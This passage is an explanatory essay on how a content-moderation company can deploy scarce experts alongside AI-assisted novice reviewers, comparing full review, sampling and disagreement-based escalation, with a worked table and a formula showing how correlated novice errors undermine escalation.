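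When a dispute is about values, such as whether a violent video is newsworthy enough to stay up, there may be no agreed correct answer to measure accuracy against. An AI assistant could still supply missing context, such as who filmed the video. But if it also recommended a verdict, it might push every reviewer toward the same verdict and hide a disagreement the company should know about.

### Three ways to use scarce experts

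A company with few experts can have them review every hard case, let AI-assisted novices decide while experts check a sample, or call in experts only when the novices disagree. The best choice depends largely on whether the novices make the same mistakes.

Suppose that experts err on 15% of hard cases and novices on 40%, as in the earlier examples, and that assistance cuts the novices' error rate to 25%. Each case has two possible verdicts, and an expert's verdict is final. For 100 hard cases, the averages are:

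| Arrangement | Expert reviews | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review every case | 100 | 15 |
| One assisted novice per case, experts check a random 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Two assisted novices with independent errors, experts settle disagreements | 37.5 | 11.9 |
| Two assisted novices who are both wrong on 20 cases, experts settle disagreements | 10 | 21.5 |

Suppose two novices review each case with an AI assistant, and experts review only the cases on which the novices disagree. If the novices' errors are independent, this is more accurate than having experts review every case, and it takes less than half as much expert time. But if the assistant leads both novices to the same wrong answer, they agree, and the case never reaches an expert.

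More generally, let e be the expert's error rate, q each novice's error rate, and s the share of cases that both novices get wrong. Experts receive a share 2(q − s) of the cases, and the overall error rate is s + 2(q − s)e. When q and e are below one half, this is lower than the expert's own error rate if

s < e(1 − 2q) ÷ (1 − 2e).

In the example, the two novices can both be wrong on fewer than about 11% of cases. Shi and colleagues' results suggest this may be hard, since assistance made people's mistakes overlap more with the AI's. The formula also assumes that experts are as accurate on disputed cases as on other hard ones, which is probably optimistic.

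A company can try to keep reviewers' errors independent by showing them evidence without a verdict, or by recording their own judgment before they see any advice. It could also give AI assistance to only one of the two reviewers. If their errors were then independent, there would be about 17 mistakes and 45 expert reviews. That is less accurate than two assisted novices with independent errors, but better than two who usually make the same mistakes.

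Sending every hard case to experts is best when mistakes are very serious, novices are clearly worse even with assistance, and there are enough experts. A case that may involve a plan for a shooting meets these conditions if experts really are better at assessing such threats. In the 100-case example, using an expert on a hard case would save 5 if novices had no assistance, but only 2 if they did. A company might then reasonably move some experts to other work, but only if it has measured how much assistance improves novices' reviews of its own hard cases, especially those the AI gets wrong.

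Checking a sample makes most sense when assisted novices are nearly as accurate as experts, or when the company can easily reverse a mistake. In the example, the ten checks prevent only one mistake on average, so they are mainly useful for showing how often the novices are wrong. The experts should judge these cases without seeing the assistant's advice, or it may mislead them too. The company should also keep checking as its reviewers gain experience, because assistance that helps them at first may later make them worse.

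Reviewers' confidence could also help determine which cases experts see. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments qualified. Confidence may be useful for prioritizing cases, but because a quarter of the confident judgments were still wrong, it is not a safe reason to close a high-stakes case.

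Using experts only for disagreements suits difficult cases that have a right answer, as long as the reviewers work independently. When reviewers disagree about values, an expert's verdict may just replace one opinion with another, so the case should go to someone with the authority to set the rule. The company should also adjust experts' scores for the difficulty of disputed cases. Experts should still check a random sample of the cases on which novices agreed, because otherwise nobody will find the mistakes the novices share.
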